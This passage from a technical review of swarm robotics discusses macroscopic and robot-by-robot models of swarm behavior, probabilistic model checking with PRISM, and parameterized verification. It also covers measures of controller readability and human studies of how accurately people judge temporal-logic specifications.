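Martinoli and colleagues then wrote equations for the full six-state controller and compared four levels of detail: the equations, a model that tracks the state of each robot, a detailed simulation, and real robots. With 8, 16 and 24 robots, the equations and the robot-by-robot model agreed well with the simulation. With only two to six robots in the smaller arena, the equations differed noticeably from the simulation, while the robot-by-robot model still matched it. Real robots, tested in groups of that size, pulled slightly fewer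 sticks than simulated ones. The researchers attribute this to the grippers, which sometimes dropped a stick early or became entangled.

The equations and the robot-by-robot model disagreed again with 200 to 600 robots, so larger swarms do not always bring the two closer. The outflow from a state depends on products of several changing numbers, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. The models are still useful because they are fast. For five robots, the robot-by-robot model ran about 25,000 times faster than the detailed simulation, which was 18 times faster than the real experiment.

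### Gathering 10, 20 and 50 robots

Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues (2012), in *Property-driven design for swarm robotics*, applied a Markov chain to a task very close to the two-spot example. The robots wander, stop on a black area and leave it with some probability. The goal is for all of them to be on the same area at some point within 1,000 seconds.

In the first version, the leaving probability was constant. PRISM, a program that calculates exact probabilities for Markov chains, found the best value for each swarm size. Even with these values, the predicted chance of success was only 75% for 10 robots, 15% for 20 and less than 0.01% for 50. The researchers therefore made robots less likely to leave when they sensed others nearby. They then simulated this version 100 times for each swarm size:

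| Robots | Predicted successes | Successes in simulation | Prediction after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 100 of 100 | – |
| 20 | 79% | 53 of 100 | 53% |
| 50 | 25% | 2 of 100 | 1% |

The model overestimated how well large swarms would perform because it left out interference between robots. Robots spend time avoiding each other, and those that stop at the edge of a black area block the way for others. To correct for this, Brambilla and colleagues lowered the chance of finding an area from 6.25% per step to 4.75% for 20 robots and 4.1% for 50. The agreement in the last column therefore comes from fitting the model to the simulation rather than from predicting its results. For 20 robots, part of the original error may have a simpler cause, since the areas listed in the paper imply a chance of 4.0%, not 6.25%.

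The uncorrected model was more successful as a design tool. In simulation, the setting it predicted to be best was the best one tested for all three swarm sizes. Ten real e-pucks with this setting also gathered in time in all ten trials.

### Checking every run with a model checker

The probabilistic model checker PRISM takes a statement in temporal logic, such as "the probability that all robots are on one area within 1,000 seconds is at least 0.9", and checks it against every run the model allows. Simulation samples only some of these runs, so it can miss a rare failure.

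The difficulty is the number of states. If each of n robots has its own copy of a machine with k states, the swarm has kⁿ combinations. Counting the robots in each state, without recording which robot is which, reduces this enormously. For a machine with five states, the numbers are:

| Robots | Each robot separately | Counts only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 million | 1,001 |
| 20 | 95 trillion | 10,626 |
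| 100 | About 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 4.6 million |

In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher put PRISM's capacity at around 10 billion states. This would be enough for 14 robots if each is modelled as a separate state machine. Timers add more states, because the model must also record how long robots have been in a state.

Konur and colleagues checked a foraging state machine designed by Wenguo Liu, Alan Winfield and Jin Sa. Its five states are searching, grabbing, depositing, homing and resting. The swarm gains energy from food and uses it by moving. In trial runs with 100 robots, the swarm gained energy overall if a searching robot's chance of finding food was above 0.5 per time step, and lost energy if it was lower. Konur and colleagues also used PRISM to confirm that, for swarms of 100 to 500 robots, the energy never fell below a chosen minimum, even as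 food became scarcer.

To handle so many robots, Konur and colleagues replaced chance with the average number of robots making each transition, rounded to a whole number. This can distort the model when a state holds few robots. If three robots each have a 10% chance of leaving a state, the average is 0.3, which rounds to zero, so the model keeps all three in place. Using averages also changes what the results mean. PRISM gave a probability of 0.59 that the swarm would keep at least its initial energy after a certain time, but the researchers had left the swarm size and the chance of finding food open. The figure therefore probably reflects how many of these settings allow the swarm to maintain its energy, rather than how often a particular swarm does so.

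The model also leaves out collision avoidance, which can take up much of a robot's time. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) compares PRISM's results with simulations of a different swarm, and in one simulation avoidance occurred more often than the robots' main state. *A Macroscopic Probabilistic Model of Adaptive Foraging in Swarm Robotics Systems*, by Liu, Winfield and Sa, addresses another simplification, that all robots are alike. Its equations allow each robot to adjust its own searching and resting times.

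### Guarantees for any number of robots

A result for 100 robots may not hold for 101. Parameterized verification aims to prove a statement for every swarm size at once. The general problem is undecidable, so no method can do this for all swarms, but it is possible for some models. Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017), in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, proved that when robots on a ring of unknown size move in step, a computer can always decide whether they avoid a forbidden situation. If the robots move at different times, this is possible only for some algorithms.

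Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, developed a method for controllers without probabilities and tried it on the alpha algorithm, which keeps a swarm within communication range. Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, extended the method to controllers with probabilities. Their software follows a few robots individually if the statement being checked mentions them. For the others, it records only which states contain at least one robot. When a robot leaves a state, the software checks both the case where it was the last one there and the case where others remain.

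This abstract model covers every larger swarm but also includes some runs that no real swarm could produce. If the probability of an event stays below a limit in the abstract model, it therefore also stays below that limit in every larger swarm. The software checks the smallest swarms separately. If the limit does not hold in the abstract model, the software returns "FAIL", which means that the limit may still hold in the larger swarms, but the software cannot tell.

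Lomuscio and Pirovano checked the chance that some robot in a foraging swarm of any size delivers food within a given time. Their abstract model gave upper bounds of 25% for delivery in fewer than four steps, 75% in fewer than eight and 95% in fewer than twelve. These upper bounds do not guarantee that the swarm will deliver anything. An upper bound is more useful when the event is harmful, such as a collision.

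Another of their examples shows that more robots can make a failure more likely. Robots move along a track and should stop between 19 and 21 units from the start. Some have a position sensor that can be wrong by up to two units in either direction. When a robot with a sensor stops, it signals the robots without sensors to stop. At 18 units, one reading in five is high enough to trigger this signal too early. If each of n robots takes one reading there, the chance of at least one false signal is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one robot and 79% for seven. For an unlimited number of robots, the abstract model gave a maximum failure probability of 1.

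In *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano added robots that sometimes drop their food on the way home. The abstract model had two million states and took about 400 seconds to build. The number of states in the model can grow exponentially with the number of states per robot, so a small controller is a practical advantage here.

### What breaks the models

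The simplest macroscopic models assume that the robots are evenly mixed, as if each one jumped to a random place at every step. This can work well. When Martinoli and colleagues rearranged the sticks in four different patterns in simulation, the predictions remained as good as before. But in a foraging swarm, robots crowd around the nest, so *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021) uses one encounter rate near the nest and another farther away. *Modeling and Mathematical Analysis of Swarms of Microscopic Robots* gives each robot a position as well as a state, so the equations describe how many robots are in each state at each place.

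Crowding also made the models' predictions inaccurate. In the small stick-pulling arena, the strip along the wall takes up 28% of the area, the zones around the four sticks 10%, and the zone around each additional robot about 6%. With eleven robots, these zones fill the arena. Beyond about ten robots, the robot-by-robot model predicted that performance would keep rising, but crowding held it back in the detailed simulation. Another version of the model erred in the opposite direction, predicting that all robots would eventually be too busy avoiding each other to pull any sticks. In the simulation, the robots formed clusters and left gaps around the sticks, where others could still work.

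The models also assume that a robot's next state depends only on its current state and, at most, how long it has been there. In the two-spot example, a robot that has just left the first spot is still next to it, so it is more likely to find that spot again than the other one, but the equations treat both as equally likely. Adding a state for "recently left the first spot" would help, but each added state makes the model larger and harder to read.

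Finally, the modeler has to supply the encounter rates. Geometry provides a first estimate, and tests with one or two robots can improve it. In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, the basic equations matched the simulated robots only qualitatively, while equations adapted to the particular robots matched them closely. A reader with only the controller can write the basic equations, which may predict that a swarm will settle on one option but not how many robots will choose it.

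### Applying the models to automatically designed controllers

People wrote the state machines in the stick-pulling, gathering and foraging tests by hand. Chocolate's machines have a similar form and at most four states, so an engineer could start to model them in the same way. Some parts of the model would require no measurement. In the small machine described earlier that switches between attraction and stop, a robot on black floor stands still for four cycles on average and then moves for one, so in a large swarm about 80% of the robots on black should be standing still at any moment.

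Other modules are harder to model. The floor conditions require an encounter rate for each color, and neighbor-count requires the distribution of neighbors around a robot. Attraction and repulsion change that distribution, which weakens the assumption of even mixing. An engineer can see from readable modules which of these problems to expect, but can't get the rates or the distribution from them.

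*Automatic Design of Verifiable Robot Swarms*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, makes such a model part of the design process. Software learns from data how one robot's observations change under a given controller, and a neural network estimates the swarm's performance from the distribution of these observations. Evaluating a controller this way takes much less computation than simulating the swarm, and the amount depends on the number of local states rather than the number of robots. These states come from what a robot senses, so the controller does not have to be a state machine.

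How to model a behavior tree depends on its shape. A Maple tree is essentially a ring of states, so the standard equations apply. If robots spend on average 10, 20 and 30 seconds in three successive behaviors, in the long run a sixth, a third and half of the swarm will be in them, respectively. For a tree without memory, such as the hand-written one for gathering around a black spot, an engineer can count the robots that are signaling, following a signal or exploring. The rate at which robots switch from exploring to following then depends on how many robots are signaling and how far their signals reach.

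A neural network has no named states to count. The Kheperas used a small one to avoid obstacles, so Martinoli and colleagues modeled avoidance as a single state and measured how long it lasted. This was accurate enough to predict how many sticks the robots pulled, but they expected the method to work poorly for a robot that does little besides search and avoid obstacles.

Density models describe how the number of robots per unit of area changes over time, without using named states. *PDE-Constrained MPC of Motility-Induced Phase Separation in Robotic Swarms* (2026) derives such a model from the motion of individual robots, including their collisions, to predict and control how strongly they cluster. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) uses learned physical parameters to connect a swarm's density to the motion of its robots, and tests the method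 on real robots in foraging, navigation in formation, and search and rescue. Engineers can use equations like these to predict where a swarm will gather, but not to identify which rule made a particular robot stop.

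## Measuring readability by size and by testing readers

Researchers can test a mathematical model by comparing its predictions with what simulated or real robots do, but they rarely test claims that a controller is readable in a comparable way. Most support such claims, if at all, by counting the controller's parts, which is quick and easy to repeat. A more direct method is to show the controller to people and check whether they can work out what the robot will do. Few researchers have tried this, even with related descriptions of robot behavior, and their participants made many mistakes.

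### Counting boxes and arrows

Iovino and colleagues counted the elements in each diagram for their fetch-and-carry robot as a function of M, the number of actions the robot can perform.

The behavior trees come from a planner that works backward from the goal. Each action has a condition that checks whether the action's result already holds, and a selector joins the two. There are also about half as many sequence nodes as actions, so a tree with M actions has about 3.5M nodes. A line connects every node except the root to its parent, which brings the total to about 7M − 1 nodes and lines.

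In these state machines, each action is a state. One extra state determines where to resume after a failure, and another marks the end of the task. A machine with M actions has about 5M + 4 elements, counting both states and arrows. Each action that must be able to interrupt all the others, such as recharging the battery, adds M − 1 arrows.

Iovino and colleagues also considered a hierarchical state machine, which nests state machines inside one another and behaves exactly like the tree. For ten actions, their formulas give these totals:

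| Controller | All graphical elements | Elements a designer can edit |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior tree | 69 | 35 |
| State machine | 54 | 54 |
| State machine in which two actions can interrupt all others | 72 | 72 |
| Hierarchical state machine that copies the tree | 357 | 287 |

The simple state machine is smaller than the tree by the first count but larger by the second, because the second leaves out the tree's connecting lines. The hierarchical machine has five times as many elements as the tree, although both make the robot do the same thing. The counts therefore depend on the notation as well as the complexity of the behavior.

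Edit distance measures how much a diagram has to change. It is the smallest number of boxes and arrows that someone must add, remove or replace to turn one diagram into another. Iovino and colleagues started with a robot that had four actions and made four changes:

| Change | Tree | State machine | Hierarchical machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuck in the arm after grasping | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Try a safer route if the first one fails | 2 | 4 | 4 |
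| Drive to a docking station at the end | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| Recharge whenever the battery is low | 8 | 8 | 17 |

The tree has no clear advantage here, but it would have one in the last row if the controller were larger. The state machine needs an arrow to the recharging state from every other state, so with 20 actions its distance would be 24, while the tree's would still be 8. Edit distance is thus a reasonable measure of how much work it takes to maintain a controller, but it does not measure whether the maintainer understands the result.

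A third measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a diagram. Every behavior tree scores 1, the best possible value, whether it has eight nodes or 5,000.

Swapping the two subtrees that made the same robot drive back and forth forever changes none of these numbers, because both versions have the same parts. Iovino and colleagues concede that readability is hard to quantify and often subjective. They also think an operator would need more training to follow a running tree than a state machine. In a state machine, the arrows leaving the current state show everything that can happen next, while a tree can jump to a distant branch at any tick.

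### A shorter controller that is harder to follow

An engineer could also write the three-rule list from the classifier example (turn right if there is an obstacle on the left, otherwise turn left if there is one ahead, otherwise go forward) as a formula,

action = max(2L, F).

L is 1 if there is an obstacle on the left, F is 1 if there is one ahead, and each is otherwise 0. A result of 0 means forward, 1 means turn left and 2 means turn right. Both versions choose the same action in all four situations, and the formula is much shorter. But readers have to remember what its numbers stand for and work out that the 2 makes an obstacle on the left take priority over one ahead.

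The formula is also harder to change than the list of rules. To give priority to the obstacle ahead, an engineer can swap the first two rules and move the word "otherwise". The formula would have to become 2L(1 − F) + F, which is not an obvious edit.

Even the list saves space by leaving conditions for the reader to work out. Its last rule, written in full, is "if there is no obstacle on the left and none ahead, go forward". In a list of ten rules, the last "otherwise" would replace nine such conditions.

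### Scoring programs without people

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses two scores as a substitute for human tests, which are expensive and whose results depend on who the readers are. The scores correspond to the two quantities in Lipton's definition of simulatability. The time a computer needs to choose one action stands in for the effort of tracing a single decision, and the program's size in bytes stands in for the effort of reading all of it.

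Before its readability is measured, each controller is "unfolded" into plain Python, with every calculation and comparison written out in order. Otherwise, a single line can call a ready-made function that performs thousands of calculations. Without unfolding, controllers of the same type received almost the same score regardless of how many parameters they had.

Kohler and colleagues distilled trained networks into about 40,000 smaller controllers, including decision trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. Trees were more readable than networks when measured by computing time, but when measured by program size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters, as one would expect from Lipton's argument. The best compromise between readability and performance was a small network for landing a simulated spacecraft and a tree for Pong.

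One of their examples is a complete controller for a toy car that must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It computes three scores from the car's position x and speed v, and chooses the action with the highest score:

push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63

push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

This program is very small and easy to step through, but its strategy only becomes clear after some algebra. At the bottom of the valley, where x is about −0.52, the controller pushes left if the car is rolling left at more than about a seventh of its top speed. Otherwise it pushes right, unless the car is moving right at almost full speed. So it mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving.

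The evidence that the two scores reflect human understanding is indirect. Kohler and colleagues compare them with user studies from 2010 and 2011, which found decision trees easier to understand than models based on equations, and with a 1999 paper reporting that people rate large and small models of the same type differently. Computing time fits the user studies' finding better than program size does. Neither score reflects what names mean. Renaming an input from "s[0]" to "distance_to_nest" would make the program larger in bytes, although most readers would find it clearer.

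Expert opinion is another substitute for testing readers. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) compares behavior trees, state machines and two other notations. Researchers whose work it drew on were asked to rate its findings. Their ratings are some evidence that the comparison describes the notations correctly, but not that a newcomer could understand a mission written in one of them.

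### 62 readers and a game of capture the flag

The most thorough test of readers concerns temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. Many researchers present it as a form of robot control that people can read. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim, none of which had tested it on anyone other than their own authors.

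Siu and colleagues used signal temporal logic (STL), which can state, for example, that a robot's height must always stay below 1.69 between two points in time, or that the robot must eventually reach a certain area. An STL specification only limits which plans the robot may follow, and software picks a plan within those limits.

The participants saw a map of a simple capture-the-flag game and a specification for the blue team. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home without getting too close to the red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

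- The specification is valid, meaning that every plan it allows wins the game.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because it allows a plan that loses.

Suppose a specification requires only that blue reach the flag within 20 steps and be home within 40. A plan that sends blue straight past a red player meets both deadlines but loses. The specification is therefore invalid, even if it also allows many winning plans.

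The 62 participants came from the general public and from research groups that work with formal methods. After an introduction and practice questions with feedback, each judged 30 cases. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the highest scorer received a bonus.

On average, they answered 13.6 of the 30 correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would give about 50%.

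Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety check, wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because the approved rule permits an accident.

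### Training, presentation and confidence

Siu and colleagues had expected training, a friendlier format and shorter specifications to help. The results supported only the first of these, and not strongly:

| Factor | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiarity with formal methods | Significant but weak (rank correlation of 0.28) |
| Level of education | Significant in the main analysis, but not in a follow-up test |
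| Format (formula, English text or decision tree) | No significant effect |
| Size (17 to 49 symbols) and depth of nesting | No significant effect |

Participants preferred the English text, which replaced the symbols with indented lines, but they did no better with it. Unfamiliar symbols alone therefore can't explain their mistakes. Participants could read what each rule meant in the English text, but they still had to work out everything it allowed.

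The size result weakens the case for measuring readability by counting symbols but doesn't refute it. Readers gave slightly more wrong answers about larger specifications, and Siu and colleagues note that stronger influences may have hidden a real effect of size. Even their longest specifications were simple compared with the rules most mobile robots would need.

Participants were also poor judges of their own answers. Their average confidence was only about a tenth of a standard deviation higher when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were highly confident in both cases, with no significant difference in confidence, so asking them how sure they were would have revealed almost nothing about which answers to trust.

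A readable format could make this problem worse. A page of plain English can easily make people believe that they have understood the robot, while few would believe that after looking at the 50 weights of EvoStick's network. However, the experiment doesn't show that the format causes overconfidence, because no participant judged an opaque controller.

### One run or every run

Earlier research had found similar problems among people with formal training. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and others that tested trained computer scientists on Z, another formal language. The participants often relied on everyday reasoning that did not fit the logic. Short courses helped them read the specifications but not interpret them correctly. In a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students of formal methods answered 89% of questions about Z's symbols correctly, but only 63% of those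 about incomplete operations.

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports a two-year study of the errors people make with linear temporal logic. Learners and researchers made similar errors, most often when translating English into logic. This is a concern for anyone who writes rules for robots, because a small translation error can produce a faulty system.

In part of their study, Greenman and colleagues asked participants whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, though people again had more trouble with the negative cases. Greenman's participants had more training and only two answers to choose from. Their task was probably also easier, because checking one sequence only requires following it from start to finish, whereas approving a specification requires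 making sure that it allows no bad sequences.

The same difference matters for robot controllers, because an accident investigator with a log has to explain one run, while a safety engineer has to ask whether any run could end badly. The results for temporal logic are a reason for caution mainly about the second task.

### Making readers show their work

If people approve specifications because they stop searching too early, making them search longer might help. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a similar but simpler game. A blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps while staying more than one space away from the red players. Participants answered only "valid" or "invalid".

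Among the 55 participants, one group only answered ten questions, while two other groups had to draw routes on the map before answering. Calling a specification valid required three winning routes that satisfied it, and calling it invalid required one losing route that satisfied it. For one of the two groups that drew routes, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

| Group | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
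|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes required, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes required, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, but neither accuracy nor average confidence differed significantly between the groups. The overall accuracy of 65% is not clearly better than the 45% in the earlier experiment, because guessing between two possible answers gives 50%. These figures leave out eight people who gave up. Hurley and colleagues conclude that an accuracy of 60–70% would be unacceptable for most real uses.

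The routes people drew help explain why the exercise had so little effect. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification. But when a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who correctly rejected it. The people who wrongly approved it could follow the rules well enough to find a winning route, but did not find a losing one. Some people who gave the right answer supported it with a route the rules did not allow.

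Finding three winning routes doesn't prove that a specification is valid, because a single losing route is enough to make it invalid. One participant looked for a losing route by imagining a robot that was trying to get caught and checking whether the rules would let it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such counterexamples, and wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants, who do this for a living, might outperform experts in formal logic.

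### Feeling that one understands, and being right

Researchers have run one controlled experiment on the two most common readable forms of robot controller, behavior trees and state machines. In *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines*, Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues (2025) had end users specify missions in both, using the Groot editor for behavior trees and the FlexBE tool for state machines.

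In the experiment, participants rated both forms above 3 on a five-point scale for comprehension, with hardly any difference between them. State machines received slightly higher ratings for usability. The correctness of the missions was comparable, but Dragule and colleagues emphasize that it needs to improve.

A comprehension rating shows how well people think they understand something. The experiments with temporal logic make it risky to treat such ratings as evidence of actual understanding. Correct missions are better evidence, but they mainly test whether people can write a controller. A person might write a good behavior tree for their own plan and still misread one that a search evolved.

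The experiment also compared two specific tools, so the small usability advantage may come from FlexBE rather than from state machines in general. Dragule (2026), whose thesis *Programming Robots for Activities of Everyday Life* includes this experiment, considers better interfaces, tutorials and basic training essential for both.

Ashrov, Sturm and colleagues came closer to a real reading test in *A Study on the Comprehensibility of Behavioral Programming Variants*. They had 109 engineering students read programs for a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers passengers on a grid. The students had to work out the order in which a program would handle events, whether it met its stated requirements, and which requirements a given piece of code implemented.

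The programs consisted of many small parts called b-threads, each meant to cover one requirement. At every step, a b-thread can request an event, wait for one or block one. The system then carries out an event that at least one b-thread requests and none blocks. In a smart home, for example, one b-thread might request that the lights go off when a room is empty, while another blocks this during an emergency. Someone who reads only the first b-thread will wrongly expect the lights to go off in an empty room during an emergency.

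The comparison was between ordinary b-threads and a newer variant in which a shared data model determines when each b-thread is active. The newer variant's b-threads are shorter and match the requirements more closely, but the reader also has to keep the data model in mind. Here too, shorter parts did not make the whole program easier to follow. The students generally understood the ordinary variant better and were more confident about it, although the newer one had an advantage for some complicated rules.

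### People who watch swarms

Experiments on people and swarms usually test how well someone can supervise or predict robots on a screen or in an arena. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, summarize one in which people had to predict a swarm's future state from four kinds of display:

| Display | What people saw |
|---|---|
| Full information | The position and heading of every robot |
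| Center and ellipse | An ellipse around the center of the swarm |
| Enclosing ellipse | Leaders at the edge of the swarm |
| Clustering | Leaders spread evenly through the swarm |

People predicted spatial properties most accurately with the first two. The ellipse needs much less data, so it is useful when communication is poor. It may also be a good example of the summaries that experts asked for in the survey by Naiseh and colleagues.

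In an experiment, Roundtree and colleagues had one operator supervise four groups of 200 simulated aircraft, which had to choose the best of several sites. They compared two decision-making models and two displays, one showing every aircraft and the other showing each group abstractly. No combination was best on every measure, so a display that helps with one model or task may not help with another.

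Other experiments measure how people cope with a swarm or feel about it. In *From One to Many* (2024), participants sat beside a small arena and used a single button to stop robots from leaving it, while the number of moving robots varied from 1 to 15. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), people watched or joined a simulated swarm whose speed and communication varied, and reported how they perceived the robots socially.

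A display shows some of what a controller's text leaves out, such as where the robots are now, but it does not show the rules. People who predict well from a display may just be assuming that the robots will keep moving as they are, which would fail when a rule makes the robots change direction.

### The missing test for swarms

There appears to be no published experiment in which people read a swarm's controller and predict what the swarm will do. Claims that such controllers are readable therefore rest mostly on their size, the reputation of the notation or the judgment of the researchers who studied them. Jones reduced an evolved tree from 134 nodes to nine, which made it easier to analyze, but Jones also did the analysis. Neupane and Goodrich were unusually open about relying on their own judgment, calling their tree's readability a subjective observation. High fidelity wouldn't show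 that people can read a controller either, because it compares two controllers and involves no reader.

A controller's size is an especially poor guide to how easily a reader can predict collective behavior. Gauci and colleagues' gathering rule has only four numbers, so it would rate as very readable by almost any measure of size, but specialists needed years to find the starting positions from which it fails.

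A fairly simple experiment could test readability. Participants could see a controller, the arena and the number of robots, then estimate the odds of several outcomes. The researchers would compare these estimates with the results of repeated simulations. A second group should receive only the name of the mission, because people can guess from the name alone that an "aggregation" controller gathers robots. A third group could receive a neural network for the same mission.

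Questions about changed conditions would best test whether readers understand the rules. In the earlier model with two gathering spots, the same rules split ten robots between the spots but gather twenty at one. Readers who predicted the same outcome for both swarms would have recognized the purpose of the rules without understanding their effect.

### What could make readers do better

The poor results for temporal logic, including the 45% accuracy, may not apply to robot controllers. A specification describes everything a robot is allowed to do, whereas a controller determines what it does next, or at least the probability of each possible action. A reader can predict the next action of a robot with a behavior tree by tracing a single tick, which is much easier than searching for a losing plan among all the permitted ones.

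But this reply does not help with questions about safety. To tell whether a controller could ever cause a collision, the reader again has to consider every possible run and, in a swarm, what the other robots might do.

Practice is a better reason for optimism. Participants in both STL experiments had only one session with an unfamiliar task. An engineer who works with Chocolate's twelve modules for years might learn to recognize typical strategies and mistakes. In Vinter's experiments with Z, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. But the experts in the first STL experiment were only somewhat more accurate than the novices, and no better at noticing when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues point out that such experts seldom check specifications by hand, so they may have had little practice at it.

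Tools could also help, and researchers have proposed several:

- Iovino and colleagues describe software that colors the nodes of a running tree, much like the animation that Hogg and colleagues used.
- Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs next to a specification, or asking people to pick the valid one out of several, which might counteract the tendency to approve whatever is on the screen.
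- Greenman and colleagues offer a free online tutor for temporal logic.

Software could have answered the questions about the two games by itself, because the conditions for winning were precise. The experimenters used these conditions as stand-ins for wishes that are hard to formalize, such as watching out for nearby cyclists. Hurley and colleagues therefore propose that software search for runs that only just satisfy the rules, and that a person decide whether the robot should be allowed to behave that way.
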